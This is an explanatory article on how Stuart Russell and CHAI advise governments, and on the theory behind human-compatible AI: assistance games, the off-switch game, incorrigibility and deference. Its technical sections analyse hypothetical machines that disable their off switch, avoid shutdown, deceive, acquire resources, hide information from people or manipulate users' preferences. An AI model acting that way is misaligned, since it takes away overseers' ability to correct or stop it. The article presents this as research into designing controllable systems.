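# How AI safety researchers advise governments and international organisations on human-compatible AI

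## Who advises governments about AI, and through which channels

Human-compatible AI is an approach to artificial intelligence whose proponents want machines to serve people's preferences and stay under human control. The term comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that a machine should aim only to realise human preferences, be uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Since about 2016, Russell and like-minded researchers have taken these ideas to governments and international organisations. They testify to parliaments, sit on expert groups, help to draft official texts and review for states the scientific evidence.

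Three terms recur in their advice. The first, "objective", means whatever an AI system's behaviour aims at. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to US senators in July 2023, has two examples of people supplying an objective: programmers define checkmate and write an algorithm that pursues it, and a driver gives a navigation app a destination. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may be different. They learn by imitating human writing, and the writers had goals, such as persuading a reader or selling a product. Russell told the senators that a model may absorb such goals in training and that nobody had a way to find out which ones.

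General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, is AI that people can use for many different tasks. Russell uses the term more strictly, for machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension, so he did not count the language models of 2023.

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It can happen without malice. Russell argues that a capable system with a badly chosen objective may block human interference, acquire resources or deceive people, because each helps it achieve the objective. He gives a mild present-day example in recommender systems, which choose what social media users see. Companies train these systems to maximise clicks, and he argues that they do so partly by changing users until their clicks are easier to predict.

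### CHAI and the researchers around it

Russell, a British professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016 and directs it, with Mark Nitzberg as executive director. CHAI describes its goal as turning AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". Its four sponsors are the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California technology research centre.

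Open Philanthropy has been CHAI's largest known source of money. It recommended a first grant of $5,555,550 over five years in 2016, and more than $12 million has followed, some of it for joint work with the World Economic Forum, which Russell also advises. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, with 51 participants and support from the US National Science Foundation. The Future of Life Institute, another sponsor, has its own political aims. It offers governments advice on their AI summits and publishes recommendations on the European Union's AI Act, on which Russell has also advised.

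Three other scientists appear repeatedly in the cases that follow. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of evidence, and still issues public warnings, as CBS News (2026) reported in November in *We're racing towards huge dangers*. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the Turing Award in 2000 and is among the most senior Chinese scientists to join Western colleagues in statements on AI risk.

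### Six channels of advice

The most public channel is the hearing, where legislators question an expert on the record. A House of Lords committee in Britain questioned Russell on 15 June 2023. The transcript, the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), lists eleven members present and records that the chair hoped to finish in about an hour. The committee had sent Russell questions beforehand, and he could correct the transcript or add to his evidence later. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) published the five-minute talk he gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, alongside a longer written testimony. A witness gains publicity and a permanent record, but the legislators choose the questions and can write a bill without consulting the witness again.

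A private briefing reaches people whom a hearing may not, including the staff who prepare bills. On 14 April 2023, Russell met the staff of three senators. One of the senators, Richard Blumenthal, chaired the subcommittee that took Russell's testimony that July, though nothing on record shows that the briefing led to the invitation. Both sides can speak frankly in private, but outsiders cannot check what the adviser recommended.

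Officials also appoint specialists to expert groups that meet over months or years. Members get regular access to officials and often see drafts early. The work takes time, and members put their names to compromises they might not have chosen.

Some advisers help draft official texts. Starting on 26 January 2023, Russell met several times with officials of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, about revising its definition of AI. Officials still control the drafting and states must approve the result, so one person's contribution is hard to trace.

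Researchers who write a scientific assessment can reach dozens of governments at once, and their work carries authority because those governments asked for it. But they normally may not recommend policies in the assessment.

Finally, a state can employ scientists directly, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. They can see unreleased systems and confidential information, and they work close to ministers, but they cannot easily campaign against their employer's policy. Kokotajlo described a similar trade-off in industry when he told the senators that he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely.

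### Russell's meetings, January to June 2023

Russell and his staff published a log in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023* (2023) that shows how one adviser combines these channels. It has 31 dated entries between 5 January and 15 June 2023. In the table below, "meetings" includes consultations, discussions, a dinner and two French entries that list only the host's name.

| Country, body or subject | Meetings | Speeches | Testimony | Drafting | Total |
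|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (several countries) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OECD | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| China and Singapore | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Argentina, Canada, Netherlands | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| World Economic Forum, UNESCO, UN Economic Commission for Europe | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
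| All | 17 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 31 |

The British meetings included one at 10 Downing Street and a Foreign Office consultation on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival. Russell spent three days in Beijing with senior academics and government officials. Only the OECD entry concerns the wording of an official text.

Seven of the 31 entries concern autonomous weapons. Russell told the Lords that the United Nations and the United States define these in much the same way, as weapons that can locate, select and engage human targets without human intervention. CHAI grouped the seven by subject instead of by country. They include both of his appearances as a witness, which were before British parliamentarians, so a count by country would raise the British total from four to six. States had long discussed such weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons,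 but according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, this stopped being the only forum in 2023. Russell spoke that year in Geneva and at newer meetings in The Hague and Costa Rica. This advice concerns a narrow part of human control, whether an algorithm may decide to kill. It has little to do with how a machine should learn what people want, so the total of 31 overstates how often he advised on human-compatible AI in the full sense.

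For the European Union, the log lists no dates, only "multiple calls" with members of the European Parliament and negotiators from the Commission, the EU's executive. Yet Russell and his staff at CHAI make their boldest claim here, calling his involvement "instrumental" in moving recommender systems into the AI Act's "high-risk" category. In mid-2023 that change existed only in the Parliament's negotiating position, and the Act was not yet law.

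The log's dates are also not fully reliable. It is dated 31 May 2023, but its entries run to 15 June and the same document describes a workshop of 16–18 June as already over, so somebody revised it later. The log lists Russell's evidence to the Lords committee on 24 April and his testimony to an All-Party Parliamentary Group, an informal association of members, on 15 June. However, the official transcript shows him before the Lords committee on the afternoon of 15 June. The staff may have swapped the two events, or he may have spoken to both groups that day. Elsewhere the log appears reasonably accurate. For example, a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (2023) places him on a panel in The Hague on 16 February, a day after the keynote that the log lists there.

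Russell gave the Senate a second list in July 2023, of five processes in which he was taking part:

- At the OECD he co-chaired the Expert Group on AI Futures, and he worked with OECD and EU officials on the definition of AI.
- At the World Economic Forum he co-chaired a council on the future of AI, which was then concentrating on the regulation of generative AI.
- At UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, he belonged to an expert group that helps member states turn the agency's AI principles into laws.
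- At the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative launched in 2020, he represented the United States in a working group on responsible AI.
- For the EU's AI Act he gave "extensive analysis" to the early drafting team, advised members of the European Parliament and spoke in committees.

Four of these processes belong to governments or intergovernmental organisations. The World Economic Forum is a private foundation financed largely by companies, and it cannot adopt official texts. Like the log, this list is Russell's own account of his work. The OECD's profile page, *Stuart Russell*, confirms that he belongs to the Expert Group on AI Futures. Neither list is evidence that anyone followed his advice.

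### CHAI's policy work since 2023

CHAI has not published a later log, and in 2026 its website menu still lists only the 2022–23 report (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, 2025). Evidence of its policy work since then is scattered. In *When code isn't law* (2025), Judge, Nitzberg and Russell argued that regulators cannot analyse or audit deep learning systems as they would earlier technologies, because the systems' behaviour emerges from training and not from a design. They would still keep part of the expert-agency model that has worked for aviation and nuclear power.

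Much of the direct contact with governments now goes through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose founding president is Russell. It held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of governments in the same city. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The association met at UNESCO in 2026, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*.

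At the Indian government's AI summit in February 2026, Russell represented the association, not CHAI. The speakers in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* included the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, who was communications minister when Russell visited her ministry in March 2023. According to Digital Watch, Russell argued there that safety needs coordinated international action because the harms cross borders. Fortune (2026) reported that he also spoke bluntly in New Delhi about how far companies and governments were from making AI provably beneficial.

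CHAI invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop in June 2026 and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026). The rule helps officials speak openly, and it means no public record can connect a policy to a conversation at the workshop. A month later, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) listed Nitzberg, under both CHAI and IASEAI, alongside staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

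### What each body can require of states

An adviser's influence depends partly on whether the advice goes into binding law or soft law. Binding law creates duties that a court or another authority can enforce. Soft law consists of principles and recommendations that states endorse but no court enforces. Governments still copy its definitions, officials cite it, and critics can hold a state to what it signed. Russell told the senators that much of the regulation then under way built on earlier sets of principles, including the OECD's 2019 principles.

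The OECD can adopt decisions that bind its members, but its AI principles are a recommendation, which members are expected, but not legally required, to follow. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is also not legally binding. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit recommendations to their own authorities and report on what they have done, but not to enact them. The UN General Assembly can only make recommendations on AI. The Security Council can bind every UN member when it acts against a threat to peace, and a treaty negotiated through the UN binds the states that ratify it. By contrast, EU regulations, such as the AI Act, apply directly in every member state, and the European Commission can take a government that breaches EU law to court.

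Russell's evidence to the Lords concerned the difference between a policy statement and a treaty. British ministers had said since 2013 that they had no intention of developing weapons that operate without human intervention. He asked why Britain then opposed a legally binding ban on weapons it had promised never to use. He attributed this to Britain's definition of "autonomous", which covered only machines capable of understanding "higher-level intent", so the promise excluded hardly any weapon that anyone could build. A government can change such a policy statement at will, but a treaty would have required Britain to agree on a definition with other states.

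### Four roles for a scientist

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles scientists can play in relation to policy. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves their use to others. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers without telling them what to do. An issue advocate argues for a particular course of action. An honest broker lays out the available options, sometimes adding new ones, and leaves the choice to the people accountable for it.

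Pielke illustrates four roles for scientists with a visitor to a town who wants somewhere to eat. The advocate argues for one restaurant. The arbiter answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge, and the honest broker hands over a guide to every restaurant in town. The pure scientist offers general facts about nutrition. Pielke considers all four roles legitimate, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which a scientist presents a favoured policy as if the evidence alone had settled the matter. The temptation to do this is greatest where people disagree about values and the facts are uncertain, as in most of the debate about advanced AI.

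An adviser can change roles within a single session. When the chair of the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee asked whether experts were converging on a workable definition of autonomous weapons, Russell answered as an arbiter and described the definitions in use. A few questions later he spoke openly as an advocate, telling the committee that there was "no good case for lethal anti-personnel weapons" and that he spoke for many leaders of the AI community who had signed open letters to that effect.

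## The principles: what a machine should aim at and when it should defer

Russell's advice to governments rests on a criticism of how engineers usually build AI. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine an objective and judge the machine by how fully it achieves that objective. Chess programs and route planners work this way. Russell argues that nobody can write down an objective that includes everything people care about, and that the omissions will cause harm as machines become more capable.

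### The King Midas problem

In the Greek myth, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the story to illustrate how people misstate their objectives, and adds an example from Russell's textbook. A designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly cleaning up some dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. The robot is working properly, but the objective it was given isn't what the designer wanted.

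The owner of a vacuum robot can unplug it, but in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively". He wrote that their makers had better be sure of the purpose they put in. A capable machine might block interference even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve its objective once it is switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine may also have acquired its objective in training, a possibility that people drafting official definitions of AI later had to consider.

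Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the example of a robot that removes the acid from the oceans and suffocates humanity in the process. Some reviewers did not believe that an intelligent machine would behave this way. The ethicist David Leslie could see no intelligence in it, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that general intelligence could not exist without common sense and social judgement. Today's language models partly support Mitchell, because they usually interpret loosely worded requests correctly. But the King Midas problem concerns what a machine acts on, and a machine can represent what its designer meant while still acting on what the designer rewarded.

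### Three principles for designers

Russell proposes replacing the standard model with the three principles behind the term "human-compatible": a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He wrote the principles for the people who design machines, not as rules to program into them. He uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and "behaviour" to include any choice between options.

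Making human preferences the only objective is meant to leave the machine with no wants of its own, but a machine that learns from people could easily copy theirs. Inverse reinforcement learning, a technique Russell helped develop, infers from someone's behaviour what reward that person is pursuing. A robot that used it in a kitchen every morning would learn that people pursue coffee. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. It should want the person to have coffee, and its own survival should matter only as far as it helps the person.

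A machine that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. If a person tries to switch it off, it can take this as evidence that it has misunderstood something, whereas a machine that is sure of its objective would see only an obstacle. Russell wants the machine to give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference, because a machine that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can never come to believe something to which it first gave a probability of zero.

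Learning from behaviour addresses Midas's problem, which is that people cannot list everything they care about. Their choices reveal some of what they would leave out. But people also make mistakes, act on impulse and contradict themselves, so the machine needs a theory of how choices relate to preferences. Many of the objections below concern what happens when this theory is wrong.

### The assistance game

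Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned these ideas into mathematics in 2016, three years before Russell's book. Their model, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually goes by the name of assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot, and these parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, depending on the present state and both actions;
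- a payoff that both players share, which depends on the state, on both actions and on a hidden parameter, θ (theta), that stands for the person's preferences;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later payoffs count for less.

At the start, the person sees θ, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. On every turn, both players see the state of the world, choose their actions, receive the same payoff and see what the other did.

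A policy is a rule that picks a player's action from what that player has seen so far. A solution to the game is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total payoff. This is the best the two could do if they agreed on both policies before the person learned θ. Real people and robots cannot do this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a working robot would also have to cope with misunderstandings about which convention each player is following.

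In one of their examples, a person comes to teach a robot without being told to. The two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two items in any combination. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose that every value of θ is equally probable and the true one is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected people to behave like this would learn only that θ is above one half. The average of the remaining possible values is 0.75, so the robot would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, bringing the total to 47.84.

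The two can do better if the person makes one of each item whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. She loses 0.04 by doing this, because one of each is worth only 1. But the robot can then tell that she is nearly indifferent, and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She accepts a slightly worse result in her own work to give the robot better information, purely because both of them benefit.

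The example also shows why it is hard to infer preferences from behaviour. One paperclip and one staple indicate near indifference only because a person with a strong preference would have acted differently. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what the robot should believe after an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

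Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the problem is exponentially easier than most games in which two partners hold different information, because θ is the only thing the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can play optimally if it knows the current state and the current probability of each value of θ, without remembering everything that has happened. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person acts rationally.

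### Why an uncertain machine would leave its off switch alone

The best-known result about assistance games concerns deference, a system's readiness to let people correct it, overrule it or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that is about to take some action. The action is worth U to the person, and U may be negative. The person knows U, while the robot has only probabilities. The robot has three options:

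- It can act at once and bypass the switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the plan and wait. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Assume for now that the person always makes the choice that is better for her. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). The robot does not know U, so its expected value from waiting is E[max(U, 0)], the average of max(U, 0) over all possible values of U, weighted by their probabilities.

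If the robot decides alone, it has to make one choice for all cases. It acts if the average value of U is positive and otherwise switches itself off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Now compare the two. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0. Its average therefore cannot be smaller than the average of U, and cannot be smaller than 0 either. It follows that

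E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to U being +10 and 0.3 to U being −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. Even though the action is probably good, deferring is much better, with an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

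But people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a fraction 1 − e of the good actions and a fraction e of the bad ones. Deferring is now worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. This exceeds the 1 the robot gets by acting at once only if e is below 6/13, or about 46%. Deferring can be better here even when the supervisor is very unreliable, because the robot is so unsure whether its action is good.

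A robot certain that U is 10 gains nothing by deferring. If the supervisor is perfect, it gets 10 whether or not it defers. With any other supervisor, it gets only 10(1 − e) by deferring. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the robot's confidence that the action is good changes.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect supervisor | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
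|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They also derived an exact formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve. Under this formula, the robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track U. The incentive shrinks with the size of the robot's average estimate and with the probability that the person will overrule it.

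The argument depends on the person's judgement. A lightning strike on the switch would reveal nothing about U, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one. *The Off-Switch Game* thus justifies deference to people who know something that the machine does not. It also finds that a machine will disable the switch unless it is uncertain, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms this for people who reason imperfectly.

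In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine was most useful to a person when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. They also noted a limitation of their model, in which the off switch is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

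### When the machine's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the machine has the right set of possible preferences and the right payoff formula, and lacks only the value of θ. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer gets the formula wrong.

In Carey's game a machine chooses between a safe path, worth 1 to the person, and a risky path, worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine then calculates that the risky path is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that path whatever the person orders. Learning the true value of θ makes no difference. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the game's expected value,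 which is negative overall because no outcome is worth more than 2.

Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty machine expects to do good and so has no incentive to obey. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command does help. The person can then order the safe path, followed by a shutdown. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will take any available route that avoids the place where the switch works. Carey also tried rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working machine switch itself off. A reward set to make shutdown and carrying on equally attractive fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny advantage.

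Defenders of assistance games can answer that the theorem does not cover a machine with the wrong formula, and that Russell's very wide initial uncertainty is meant to rule out such errors. Carey replies that no computer can reason over all possible worlds and preferences, so engineers will use shortcuts, and an off switch is meant for cases where those shortcuts fail. He therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a machine could probably be described within the same framework, but he does not construct one.

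*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) offers a partial remedy for a different error, in which a robot does not know about some of the things a person cares about. In the paper's simulations, a person who cared about ten features of each action gave orders, and the robot decided whether to follow them. A robot that knew of fewer than ten features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than the one that always obeyed. If designers must err, they should have the machine consider too many possible human concerns rather than too few.

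The researchers also gave the robot a way to detect the problem. It always obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each, whether it would have chosen the same action after inferring the person's preferences from that order alone. If the robot has a suitable model, its choices should nearly always match the orders. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. Carey found that the test fails when a machine's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The machine predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test and then carries out the bad action every time. The test can therefore detect a mistaken model of what people want only if the machine describes the world correctly.

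### Deference that fades

Milli and colleagues also showed that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out her preferences and acts on them does better than one that follows her literal orders. The advantage comes entirely from the times it disobeys. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were already the best ones.

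The table above shows the same thing. A machine that starts out 70% confident defers to a supervisor who is wrong nearly half the time. Once it is 99% confident, it ignores a supervisor who is wrong more than one time in fifty.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, made this into an argument against CHAI's whole approach under the name "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain only about the colour, so it has reason to study people. Once it knows the colour, it has nothing more to learn from them and no further reason to let them interfere.

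Defenders of assistance games accept that deference fades and say it should. They argue that a machine that really knows what people want would be wrong to let someone in a fit of anger shut it down, just as good parents do not do everything a furious toddler demands. MIRI's side answers that this assumes the machine has learned the right thing. They want an off switch because they doubt that any known learning method would arrive at human preferences, even with unlimited data.

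The two sides disagree mainly about whether a learning method exists that reliably finds the truth. With such a method, it does no harm for a machine to defer less as it learns, but without one the machine will defer less just as it becomes confidently wrong. Milli and colleagues took a middle position. They want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but consider it critical that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

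### When the machine knows more than the person

The original off-switch game assumes that the person has all the information the machine has. That is reasonable for a vacuum robot but not for a system that has processed a million lines of code. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption.

They describe a person who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, which she knows and her AI assistant does not. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and it knows which, while she does not. All four combinations are equally probable. If the code runs, the payoffs are these:

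| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code loses 1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2. This arrangement is worth 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since a mistake there does little harm, and asks only about code for version 2.0. This policy is worth 7/4. The best policy can therefore include acting without asking the person, even when she is perfectly rational and the assistant's goals are exactly the same as hers.

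Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the person has all its information, and never needs to if it has all of hers. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less often, as can letting the two exchange a limited number of messages. Neither change leaves the pair worse off overall, but a regulator who wants to keep people in charge could not assume that more transparency leads to more deference. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found that an assistant may have reason to hide information from a person whose goals it shares, although some of these incentives vanish if the person can tell it her preferences directly.

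### Whose preferences, and why preferences at all

The basic assistance game includes only one person, but governments act for millions of people who disagree. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned groups with competing objectives as a subject for later work.

The usual proposal is to add people's preferences together, and a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 supports it. Applied to a machine, the theorem requires that every person and the machine have consistent preferences that can be expressed as numerical utilities. If the machine also prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does, its utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities, with fixed weights. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because a person who did not know whose life she would lead would count every life the same.

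If each person's interests are weighted equally, an action worth +10 to one person and −4 to each of two others scores +2, and the machine goes ahead although two of the three object. The off switch also becomes less informative, because an objector who holds it and follows her own interests will press it, and the press gives the machine no information about the total. Somebody has to decide who holds the switch and on whose behalf, which the theorem doesn't cover.

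Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to adding preferences up, and they also doubt that preferences are the right target for a machine that serves only one person. They give several reasons:

- Some preferences are incomplete. A person choosing between two careers may have no preference yet, because the careers offer things she cannot measure on one scale. A machine that assigns each a number will rank them anyway, and may then steer her towards the one it has ranked higher.
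- Preferences change, and not always because people have learned something. People adapt to oppression and addiction. A machine that serves their present preferences may find it easiest to alter them, which is what Russell accuses recommender systems of doing.
- Behaviour does not settle what somebody prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that the same actions fit a person who competently pursues her goals and a person who systematically works against them. Only further assumptions about human psychology can separate the two.

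Instead, they would have each machine follow standards that suit its role, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant by respecting the user's values, helping with hard choices without making them, and refusing to harm others. They believe developers already do something like this without admitting it. When companies train chatbots on human ratings, the raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and seldom report what they personally want.

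Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are closer to Russell than their title suggests. He defines preferences broadly enough to include moral values and concern for other people, and they credit him with acknowledging changing preferences and conflicts between people as problems. They also keep his principle of uncertainty, since their good assistant never assumes it knows exactly what the user wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine the two positions in an assistance game that can represent incomplete preferences.

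Russell's principles and the alternative differ on where the standard comes from. Under Russell's principles, the machine learns it by watching people, while the alternative is for people to agree on it through some political or professional process, which would give governments and standards bodies much more to do.

### A test with real people

In 2023 Russell conceded to US senators that his method was not ready for governments to mandate. Until then researchers had solved assistance games only in simple environments with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, reported the first test on a much larger scale.

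In an experiment using the building game Minecraft, a player sees the blueprint of a house and builds it block by block in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. An AI assistant helps without seeing the blueprint, so it has to infer the plan from what the player does. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints. Both gain a point whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

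Under a standard learning algorithm, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because early in training it did not know the plan and made mostly mistakes. The researchers then tried rewarding it only for its own correct blocks, which helped a little. They noted that this was no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

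Their solution, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. One part of its neural network predicts the blueprint and another predicts the player's next action. The program uses both predictions to simulate many ways the game could continue, then chooses the action that looks best on average across the goals the player might have.

To train the assistant, the researchers also needed a simulated player. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and tried eight models of human behaviour. Models that assumed nearly rational players were badly wrong: they finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25%. The assistants trained with these models performed worst. The best simulated players combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. The objection about wrong models of people therefore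 applies in practice, although in this case a modest amount of data greatly reduced the problem.

The researchers compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained by imitation, the method developers use in the early stages of training chatbots. The results below are averages for each assistant when paired with the best simulated player.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
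|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict players | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen study participants then each built the same house once for practice and once in each of four conditions, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human helper. They did not know which assistant was which. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the rest itself.

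This is good evidence that uncertainty about the goal can make a machine more useful as well as safer. It is weaker evidence about control, because the players had no off switch and no assistant had anything to gain by resisting them. The researchers could also score every training session because they had the blueprint, but nobody has a blueprint of what a person wants from life. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as the hidden goals and having another language model judge whether the assistant has completed the task. That judge could introduce the errors that Carey described. The researchers also did not compare AssistanceZero with the full method that companies use for chatbots, which is hard to apply to Minecraft.

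*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) examines an assistant that interacts with a person repeatedly, sees only her actions and never learns directly what she wanted. This setting is closer to the position of a commercial assistant than a single game with known rules is. The paper measures how far the pair falls short of what they could have achieved together.

### Two other answers

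Russell wants machines that act for people and remain unsure what people want, whereas Yoshua Bengio would prefer the most capable machines not to act at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

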